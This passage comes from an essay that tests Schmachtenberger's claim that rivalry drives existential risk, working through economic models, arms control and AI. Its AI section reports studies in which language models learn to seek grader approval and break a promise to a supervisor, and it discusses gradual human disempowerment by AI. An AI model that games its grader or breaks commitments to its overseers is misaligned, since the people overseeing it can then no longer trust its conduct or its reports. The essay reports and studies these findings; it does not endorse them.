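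Accidents of this kind can happen without rivalry. A peaceful world would still want vaccines, so it would still keep dangerous viruses in freezers, and tired people would still make mistakes. But rivalry can add to the risk. The anthrax that escaped in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, killing at least 68 people, almost certainly came from a secret weapons programme that would not have existed without rivalry. The secrecy also made it harder for others to learn from the accident.

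The known laboratory escapes came nowhere near ending civilization. The 1977 flu was mild for most young people, and the SARS escapes infected very few. An accident on a much larger scale would need a far deadlier virus. Somebody might make one in an arms programme, but also in a laboratory trying to prepare for the next pandemic.

### AI with and without competitors

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. This could happen even to a developer with no competitors, because modern systems acquire their goals through training rather than from code that developers write line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin at the end of a video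 game level. The program learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes such unintended goals as common. Brown and Young studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting programs in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

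In a language model, the unintended goal may be to please the grader. This is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of the same OpenAI model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that made them choose between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

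A version of the model from earlier in training broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding a finished task, and 24 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions again favored the grader more, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed much less.

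These versions all came from one training run, which included no safety training, so a finished product might behave differently. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness and similar traits, and alignment improved. Evidently, training can make a model seek reward but doesn't always do so.

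Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. An invented example shows the kind of pressure the framework is meant to measure. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10 percent of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time while the rest succeed 50 percent of the time. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success, the odds of reasoning about the grader grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. This small advantage raises the share of attempts that involve such reasoning to about 41 percent after ten rounds and 81 percent after twenty.

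A trait can even spread without being rewarded itself. In a simple simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a trait that tended to accompany good actions still became more common. Van der Weij and colleagues also predict that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. A program can learn the tricks of a single game, but when it trains on thousands of different tasks, it gains more from a general habit of working out what scores well.

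None of these mechanisms requires a second company. A single AI developer, with no hostile state or impatient investor to hurry it, could train a model with a flawed grader and get the same result. Schmachtenberger could object that training itself involves competition, since one way of behaving displaces another, much as one culture displaces another in his history of the plough. The two are similar, but competition within training is not rivalry between people or groups, and persuading companies to cooperate would not remove it. His 2023 account, in which the trouble comes from pursuing narrow goals, describes the problem much better, because a grader measures only part of what its developers want.

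Rivalry probably still makes a large difference, because a race gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly. But having several developers has one advantage, because outsiders can compare their models to find out whether they all share a fault, as the Olmo experiment tried to do.

The theory accounts better for slower disasters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that did not. A state that relied on human officers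 and planners would fear falling behind its neighbours.

The companies that gained most could then spend some of their profits on persuading governments to remove the remaining restrictions. Governments that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, as already happens in some states that depend on oil revenue. Even if no AI system seized power or disobeyed an instruction, people might lose almost all their influence while still being able to vote. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses would outbid them.

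This is a multipolar trap in which people who refuse to take part lose out, as in Schmachtenberger's story of the plough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many parties' actions. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe motives that don't depend on competition. AI officials would work around the clock and, if their masters could control them, would not take bribes or challenge orders. Lonely people might choose AI companions for their patience. A united world could drift in the same direction for convenience, though it would find it much easier to stop because nobody would gain an advantage by continuing.

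*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause in AI progress would therefore also prevent disempowerment, even if companies remained as competitive as ever. Schmachtenberger's theory focuses on rivalry partly because he assumes that technology is unstoppable, which rules out such a pause.

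### A ruler with no rivals

Permanent oppressive rule over the whole world is the hardest case for the theory. It could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, and Schmachtenberger names oppression as one of the two bad futures. Yet it could come about because rivalry had ended. One state might defeat all the others, or frightened governments might hand their weapons to a single authority that later refused to give up power.

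Rivalry between states has often limited tyranny. Refugees can escape from a dictator to another country, and it took rival armies to bring down Nazi Germany in 1945. A world ruler would have no neighbours to shelter refugees or send an army. The other traditional limit on rulers is that they need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an angry population can make a country ungovernable. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this limit, because it could do the work of police and soldiers and help a government stop protests before they grew. A world tyranny with the tools of 1750 would probably have broken up within a few generations, but one with AI might last longer.

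Schmachtenberger has a good reply. Rulers who oppress their subjects are getting ahead at the expense of others, which is what he means by rivalry. A world under a tyrant would therefore have ended the contest between states, but not rivalry itself.

This answer deals with most real tyrants, who have usually lived in luxury. It works less well for rulers who sincerely believe that they are protecting everyone. A council might live no better than anybody else, yet watch every home and forbid people to question its rules because it fears that someone will engineer a plague. The council gains nothing from its subjects' losses, but it is wrong about what they need, and nobody can correct it. Schmachtenberger would have to call this rivalry as well, or admit that a lack of rivalry does not protect against a permanent mistake.

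The reply also weakens his practical advice. A treaty or a world government might end arms races, but it could not make every official unwilling to dominate others. If arms races ended while some officials still wanted to dominate, the danger of nuclear war would fall, but the danger of tyranny might rise. He sees this problem, which is why he wants a third attractor. But it means that reducing rivalry between states does not always reduce the total risk, although it should if rivalry simply generates that risk.

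### How much "technology" explains

Every human-made risk in the table depends on powerful technology, if one counts the tools that would keep a tyranny in power. This is only weak support for the list, because people with spears cannot kill everyone on Earth. Schmachtenberger acknowledges in the blog text from Civilization Emerging that without technology people would not have the power to cause existential risk at all, so naming technology as a cause of human extinction explains little.

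Technology and rivalry are both real causes of catastrophic war, but which one is worth mentioning depends on what varies between the cases being compared. A war could destroy civilization today but could not in 1900. People were at least as quarrelsome then, so the difference has to be the weapons. People also worry about nuclear war between India and Pakistan but not between Britain and France. Since all four countries have nuclear weapons, rivalry is the better explanation for that difference.

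A useful theory would also help us identify which technologies are dangerous. The loose idea of exponential technology doesn't do this, since video games have improved enormously since 1980 without threatening anyone's survival. Schmachtenberger's emphasis on destructive power spreading to small groups does help, because it applies to engineered viruses but not to better video games.

Some technology makes people safer. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit around a larger one. A civilization with the tools of 1750 could not do that, so it would have to rely on luck to avoid an asteroid impact.

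### Causes that multiply

It is tempting to ask how much of the danger comes from rivalry and how much from technology. If the two multiply, as Schmachtenberger's best-known sentence suggests, the question has no answer. Let harm be rivalry times power:

*H* = *R* × *P*

If either *R* or *P* falls to zero, so does *H*, so each cause seems responsible for all of the harm, as can happen with Ord's risk factors. The harm can't be meaningfully divided between them, just as a field's area can't be divided into a share from its length and a share from its width.

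The same difficulty arises when harm increases. Suppose that over a century rivalry rises from 1 to 2 and power from 1 to 10. Harm then rises from 1 to 20, an increase of 19. If we count the change in power first, power adds 9 and rivalry adds 10. If we count the change in rivalry first, rivalry adds 1 and power adds 18. Power therefore accounts for either 9 or 18 of the 19 units, depending only on the order of the calculation.

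So nobody can defend or attack the list by claiming that rivalry causes some fixed percentage of existential risk. But people can compare the effects of changes they might make. In this formula, cutting either cause by a tenth cuts the harm by a tenth, so it makes sense to reduce whichever is easier to reduce. Schmachtenberger thinks that is rivalry. Someone who found it easier to restrict a few dangerous kinds of research than to change human relations would start with the research instead.

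The formula leaves out accidents and lone attackers. A slightly better one, which is also only an illustration, adds a term *E* for error and a term *M* for malice:

*H* = *P* × (*R* + *E* + *M*)

Suppose *R* is 8, *E* and *M* are 1 each, and *P* is 1, so that harm is 10 and most of it depends on rivalry. If people end rivalry, harm falls to 2. But if power then doubles every ten years and people become no more careful, harm returns to 10 in about 23 years. Ending rivalry would then only postpone the problem, which is Schmachtenberger's own objection to averting disasters one by one.

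He could fairly object that power would grow more slowly without rivals, and that people who were not in a hurry would make fewer mistakes. *P*, *E* and perhaps *M* would then all improve when *R* fell, which would make rivalry an even better place to start. But ending rivalry still would not be enough, because errors would have to keep falling for as long as power kept rising.

### What the list was meant to explain

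The claim covers only risks that humans cause, so it excludes natural ones. This omission matters little for human extinction. Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping it out in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be only about 5 percent, so the true risk is probably lower. Our survival is weaker evidence about the risk of disasters that fall short of extinction, such as a supervolcano that ruined harvests for several years and killed a billion people. Rivalry wouldn't cause the eruption, but countries that refused to share their grain could greatly increase the death toll.

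A better defence is that the list is meant to explain why new dangers keep appearing, not to name the trigger of each disaster. In the interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger compares a strong incentive to an empty niche, which some species will sooner or later evolve to fill. If war is profitable, somebody will find a way to profit from it, and blocking one method leads people to look for another. On this view, better locks on laboratories are worth having, but they do nothing about the reasons people make dangerous viruses.

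Nuclear weapons support this defence, since governments built them to win or deter wars. So does the present rush to build powerful AI. But curiosity and the wish to cure diseases also produce dangerous knowledge. The gene-editing method CRISPR grew out of research into how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, and doctors now use it to treat sickle cell disease. Scientists in a world without rivals would still have both motives, so they would keep drawing balls from Bostrom's urn, though perhaps more slowly. They might also publish more freely, because nobody would think of the results as weapons, which would help a lone attacker.

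Schmachtenberger's claim holds for most human-made risks, but not all. Rivalry is close to necessary for nuclear war and state-engineered plagues. It makes climate change and gradual disempowerment much harder to prevent, and it probably makes accidents and misaligned AI more likely. It also gives people a steady reason to invent new dangers. These effects justify a great deal of work on arms control and agreements between AI developers. But even if that work succeeded completely, people would still need safe laboratories, ways to stop a lone killer, tests for AI systems developed without competitive pressure, and some means of removing whoever was in charge.

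## Is catastrophe certain if rivalry continues?

Attempts to reduce rivalry may fail, and Schmachtenberger says on The Jim Rutt Show that without anti-rivalrous systems "the human experiment as we know it is finite in duration". This goes further than saying that rivalry is dangerous, and whether it is true depends on how the danger changes over time.

### What "self-terminates" has to mean

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, provided that none has happened before. If the hazards in successive years are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the chance of surviving *n* years is

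*S* = (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₙ)

If the risk of catastrophe stays at 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance of surviving a thousand years is about 0.004 percent, and it approaches zero over longer periods.

If the hazard is 1 percent a year for ten years, 0.5 percent a year for the next ten, and keeps halving every decade, the yearly hazards add up to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2. The chance of surviving forever is then about 82 percent, even though the hazard never reaches zero.

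As long as every hazard is below one, the chance of long-run survival falls to zero only if the hazards add up without limit. (For a small hazard *h*, 1 − *h* is very close to e⁻ʰ, so multiplying the chances of survival amounts to adding the hazards.) Catastrophe can be certain even if the hazard keeps falling. If the hazard is 1 percent in the first year, 1/2 of 1 percent in the second, 1/3 of 1 percent in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of lasting a million years is about 87 percent.

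"Self-terminates" could mean only that humanity won't last forever, which may be true of a peaceful civilization too. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If that risk never fell, a natural disaster would eventually end even a civilization without rivalry. The claim matters for anyone's plans only if it means that rivalry brings catastrophe much sooner, within centuries. Schmachtenberger seems to mean this, since he agreed when Rutt described him as expecting the end "relatively soon" unless society changes.

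Even someone who finds Schmachtenberger's argument convincing should hesitate to call catastrophe certain. A person who is 90 percent sure that the yearly risk of catastrophe will stay at 1 percent, and gives a 10 percent chance that it will halve every decade, should put the chance of long-run survival at about 8 percent. Those are terrible odds, but to be certain of catastrophe, that person would have to rule out every path on which the risk falls fast enough for long-run survival to be possible.

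### Why a richer world might become safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a reason to think the risk could fall. In their first model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising and never returns to an earlier level. Each level adds risk in proportion to its hazard and the time spent there. If a dangerous stage has a hazard of 1 percent a year and lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is about 61 percent. If faster progress shortens the stage to 25 years, the chance is about 78 percent.

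Moving faster helps only if it eventually leads to safety. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping doesn't help either, because the risk would remain at some level above zero and add up without limit over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The world might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century again.

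Nothing in this first model shows that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that, as the philosopher David Thorstad has emphasized, people have mostly asserted without a strong defence that the dangerous period is temporary. Their own defence is that rich societies will pay more for safety. In their second model, a planner decides each year what share *x* of possible consumption people will enjoy. The rest goes on safety, either through direct spending or through bans on profitable but risky technology. The hazard is

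*δ* = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *A* is the level of technology and *k* is a constant. In their main example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving the share that people consume cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology but consumes no more than before therefore ends up with half the hazard. The formula concedes to pessimists that, without new safety measures, better technology always makes the world more dangerous.

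While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal to them, so they accept the danger. Once they are richer, they gain little from consuming more and have a better future to lose, so the planner starts giving up consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises as a country industrializes and falls once its people can afford to clean up.

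Their simulation starts in 1949. Its hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks around the middle of this century, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Faster progress does help in this model, but a fairly small loss of care could cancel the benefit.

The result depends on several assumptions. Safety spending must be effective enough to outpace the growing danger (β must be larger than α in the formula). Otherwise people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards nothing. Survival in the model also requires each doubling of consumption to benefit people less than the one before, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think most economic evidence supports. If every doubling brought the same benefit, another would always be worth some risk, and the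 hazards would add up without limit.

The planner must also be willing to impose huge sacrifices. With the numbers Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, people are giving up at least 70 percent of what they could consume a century after the sacrifices begin. Better technology means they still live better than their ancestors, but no real society has come close to giving up that much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think the true effort is much larger, because that figure leaves out what people forgo when regulation keeps them from using dangerous technology.

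*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to some evidence that societies shift towards safety as they grow richer. Health care takes up a rising share of spending, and research on alternative energy has increased sharply. The rise in health spending is weak evidence that societies will also spend more on preventing human extinction, because people who buy health care get most of the benefit themselves, while preventing extinction protects everybody, including rivals who paid nothing.

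### When speed is itself dangerous

Some dangers come from introducing a technology rather than from living with it, as in Bostrom's urn, where each ball drawn is a new invention. If every draw carries the same fixed risk, drawing ten balls is equally dangerous whether it takes one year or ten, and the safest course is to stop drawing. If hurrying makes each draw riskier, speed increases the total danger unless policy compensates for it.

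The real world probably has both kinds of danger. Suppose existing dangers add 0.2 percentage points of risk for each year that a risky stage lasts, while haste adds a total of 500 points divided by the number of years. Passing through the stage in 25 years then adds 5 + 20 = 25 points, 50 years adds 10 + 10 = 20, and 100 years adds 20 + 5 = 25. In this invented case, the middle speed has the lowest total risk. In a later version of their work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

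In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that they are not arguing against regulating risky technology, because growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation forward. The business newsletter 2PM therefore went too far in *Strategy* (2026) when it drew from their result the lesson for executives that risk "is outrun". Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how growth could be fatal if safety measures improved at a rate that didn't depend on it. Suppose the hazard is proportional to technology's power divided by the square of the time elapsed. If power grows with the square root of time, the total hazard is finite and catastrophe is not certain. If power grows with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly for the total to stay finite, so catastrophe becomes certain.

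A pause can also be much safer than the permanent stagnation in their model if people keep learning during it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same approach to AI. In its reference scenario, the hazards add up to about 1.39, which means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause removes the danger of new advances, while the danger from existing systems shrinks as safety researchers learn more. A year of their work multiplies all later hazards by about 0.36. Applied to the whole 1.39, that would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 39 percent, not counting the risk during the pause. The speed of learning is an assumption that fits somebody's judgement of the risk, not a measurement, and whether slowing down is wise depends heavily on it.

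### How much risk is worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much danger people should accept in exchange for growth. He imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at about six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from one more year of AI is therefore worth 1% × 6 = 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people grow richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

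How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of income is worth the same, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious but quite standard assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, they should stop at once in both cases. Jones makes an exception for AI that greatly reduces deaths from other causes, because longer lives can justify much more risk than extra goods can.

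Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI despite the risk. If it has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone over the next ten years, and spending could remove up to half of that risk, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP each year. This lowers the risk only to 0.67 percent, but is worthwhile even for people who care nothing about future generations. Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied the risk and how easy it is to reduce. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

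For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which by Jones's reckoning killed about 0.3 percent of those it threatened. His figures for AI depend on guesses, but they make it fairly clear that ordinary self-interest would lead a society to spend far more on safety than it does now, if somebody could act for everyone. The society wouldn't need unusual wisdom or concern for its distant descendants.

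### What rivals do to these results

Schmachtenberger would object to that condition, since no planner governs the world. Growiec and Prettner similarly say in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that the Kuznets curve will appear unless something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents it.

Jones's numbers imply that two rival countries could each have reason to continue AI programmes that leave both worse off. Suppose each country's programme gives its own people 10 percent growth and adds 1 percent a year to the world's risk of extinction. For each country, the expected deaths from both programmes are as bad as losing 2% × 6 = 12 percent of consumption, so both would be better off if both stopped. But a country that stops alone gives up 10 percent and avoids a loss of only 6 percent, so each carries on. Jones notes that AI companies' actions have huge effects on other people, and that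 without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

We can also add rivals to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Suppose ten equal countries each cause a tenth of the hazard and choose their safety measures considering only their own citizens. Each country bears the full sacrifice of its own measures but gets only a tenth of the benefit, so it waits longer and gives up less. With the original numbers, the hazard peaks about 80 years later, at roughly 0.9 percent a year, and the chance of long-run survival falls from 65 percent to about 10 percent. With two countries instead of ten, the chance is about 50 percent.

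These are awful odds, but catastrophe isn't certain. Even selfish countries have more to lose as they grow richer, so each eventually pays to reduce its own contribution to the danger. In the long run, the hazard falls about 0.4 percent a year, the same rate as under a single planner, though from a much higher peak, so underinvestment alone doesn't prove Schmachtenberger's claim.

Worse, rivalry may eliminate those who hold back, as in the story of the plough that Schmachtenberger told on The Great Simplification. Competition would then remove the patience that a good planner needs. In the simulation, if countries could never give up any consumption, the hazard would grow by 2 percent a year without end. The chance of catastrophe would reach 50 percent in about 135 years, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

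A one-off agreement wouldn't be enough to prevent this. If all countries promised to give up half their possible consumption for safety and never went further, the hazard would drop to a quarter of its former level and then start growing again, reaching the old level in about 70 years. Rivals would have to give up a growing share as their technology improved. They could do that and remain rivals, but they would repeatedly need to verify one another's efforts and make cheating unprofitable.

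*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work. In the model, dividing the same resources among more companies shifts effort towards speed and makes disaster more likely if one of them succeeds. When the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on the size of the market. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help in some conditions. All of these would leave some rivalry in place, so the model supports Schmachtenberger's account of the problem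 better than his view that only a new kind of civilization could solve it.

### Does stopping one danger buy time?

Schmachtenberger told Rutt that averting one disaster gains little time because the situation is "basically overdetermined". An event is overdetermined if several causes would each be enough to produce it. For example, if two people independently poison a man's tea, stopping one of them won't save him.

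Removing one of ten equal dangers does little, as in his comparison with an ageing patient. If the average wait for catastrophe is 10 years, it becomes about 11. But each removal makes later ones add more time. Removing five dangers doubles the wait to 20 years, and removing the ninth lengthens it from 50 years to 100. Overdetermination is therefore a reason to deal with many dangers, not necessarily a reason to stop dealing with them separately.

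Some of the dangers may also be much more likely than others. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent. The table shows the risk that would remain if one danger disappeared and the others stayed the same, assuming the dangers are independent.

| Danger removed | Ord's estimate for the century | Total risk that remains |
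|---|---|---|
| AI that people fail to align with human values | 1 in 10 | 7.4% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 13.8% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 16.6% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 16.6% |

On these figures, removing the danger from AI would cut the total risk by more than half. If the same risks recurred every century, removing the AI risk would lengthen the average time before a catastrophe from about 550 years to about 1,300. Removing nuclear war would hardly change the total, so Schmachtenberger would be right about nuclear war but badly wrong about AI.

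These are one person's judgements, and Ord meant them as rough indications of scale. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he said the risk from climate change now looked lower than when he wrote the book, and the risk from nuclear war higher. Doubling his estimate for nuclear war would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the total. His figure for AI affects the total far more, and other people's estimates of that risk vary. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

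How the dangers compare also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Ord's figure for nuclear war is low partly because he thinks humanity would probably survive one. Among disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, nuclear war would rank much closer to the top, and the dangers would look more equal. Schmachtenberger's claim is therefore more believable for catastrophes in general than for human extinction.

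### New dangers and shared causes

Careful records of near misses could help show how equal the dangers are. Many near misses in one field and hardly any in the others would suggest that the dangers are unequal. These records are hard to interpret, because a false alarm that one officer dismissed may have been very dangerous or not dangerous at all. They are also little help in assessing technologies that don't exist yet.

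How often new dangers appear matters even more in the long run. If a new danger with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year arrives every 30 years, and people remove one just as often, the total hazard stays level and catastrophe eventually comes. If they remove dangers faster than new ones arrive, the hazard can fall towards zero. Schmachtenberger's claim is more convincing as a claim about these two rates than as a count of today's dangers.

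In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives some reason to fear catastrophe. He uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple methods that an ordinary person or small group could use to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks science will probably find some under present institutions. Before physicists understood the atom, it would have seemed absurd that bringing two lumps of inert metal together could destroy a city.

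What people have already built partly determines whether a discovery becomes such a recipe. A new germ is far less dangerous to a population that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous to a country with a working shield. One good defence could therefore remove several future dangers before anyone discovers them. But Nielsen also worries about recipes that no defence could stop, such as those for machines or organisms that are easy to make and copy themselves without limit. One such discovery could outweigh many successes elsewhere.

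Shared causes also affect the chance of survival, because they make risks rise and fall together. Imagine ten dangers, each with a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe in the coming century. If they are independent, the chance of surviving all ten is about 60 percent, and removing one raises it by about 3 percentage points. Suppose instead that the century has an even chance of being tense or calm. In a tense century each danger has a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe, and in a calm one none does. Each danger still averages 5 percent, but the chance of survival rises to about 67 percent because the disasters are concentrated in tense centuries. Removing one danger then adds only about 2 points, while ensuring a calm century adds about 33.

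This is the best arithmetical case for Schmachtenberger's approach. It requires one underlying condition to drive most of the dangers, but it doesn't require catastrophe to be certain. Researchers could test for such a condition by checking whether military spending, secrecy in laboratories and pressure to skip safety tests rise together when great powers become more hostile, and fall together when relations improve. If they do, diplomacy between rivals deserves more of the money. If laboratory accidents and failures of AI training continue at much the same rate when relations are good, more should go to people working directly on those problems.

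## How far rivals have restrained dangerous technology

Spending more on diplomacy makes sense only if rivals can keep the agreements that diplomats reach. Schmachtenberger said on The Jim Rutt Show that nobody can prevent a harm while there is a strong incentive to cause it. History allows a rough test of this claim. A case counts against it if the parties kept competing, at least some of them wanted to do the harmful thing, and the harm fell anyway. Some of the most famous successes were easier cases that don't meet all of these conditions.

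### The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third.

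The competitors were chemical companies such as DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain, and the governments that protected them. Each company feared that a ban in its own country would make it lose the market to foreign companies. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1999. Later amendments banned almost all production and use by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Members report their production and trade every year and may not trade in the chemicals with non-members. Every UN member state has joined, and production and use of the controlled substances have fallen by about 99 percent.

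Air measurements can reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had gone back to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell back within about two years.

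This is an impressive record, but the United States hardly faced a trap. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that complying with the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These figures depend heavily on how one values lives far in the future, but the estimated benefits far exceed the costs. This fits the case in the earlier model of a race where the technology harms its own user more than it helps, so a sensible actor stops regardless of what the others do.

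The response of poorer countries is closer to a real test of restraint. China and India hoped to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes, and at first both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its rich members set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra cost of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and would get $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

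The agreement worked by changing the incentive, which Schmachtenberger could say proves his point. But this took only a modest fund and a trade rule, and it left in place the companies, states and private property that he thinks must go.

### Nuclear warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union were open enemies and each badly wanted nuclear weapons, so arms control is a harder test. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count, estimates that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, a fall of 83 percent.

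The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972. A 1987 treaty got rid of 2,692 shorter-range missiles and let each side's inspectors watch the other side destroy its missiles. A 1991 treaty made deep cuts in long-range forces, and in the same year both presidents withdrew thousands of battlefield weapons without a treaty. According to Knox's *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), New START, which took effect in 2011, was the eighth formal agreement of this kind.

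The treaties only partly explain the reduction in weapons. Kristensen and colleagues note that most of it happened in the 1990s, when the Cold War was over and Russia could not afford its arsenal. Stockpiles shrank fastest when rivalry eased, as Schmachtenberger would predict.

The last years of New START are better evidence against him. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host could cover as long as the number remained clear. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* puts the limit at 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia, at war with a US-armed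 Ukraine, suspended its part in the treaty and stopped sending data.

Yet American officials found no large breach. They reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that they could tell even this much without inspectors, using satellites and other intelligence. Two hostile states therefore stayed at or close to the limits for three years without on-site inspections.

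New START expired on February 5, 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States did not answer a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally for another year. Russia said it would respect them for as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that covers China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, but China refuses to take part while its arsenal is so much smaller.

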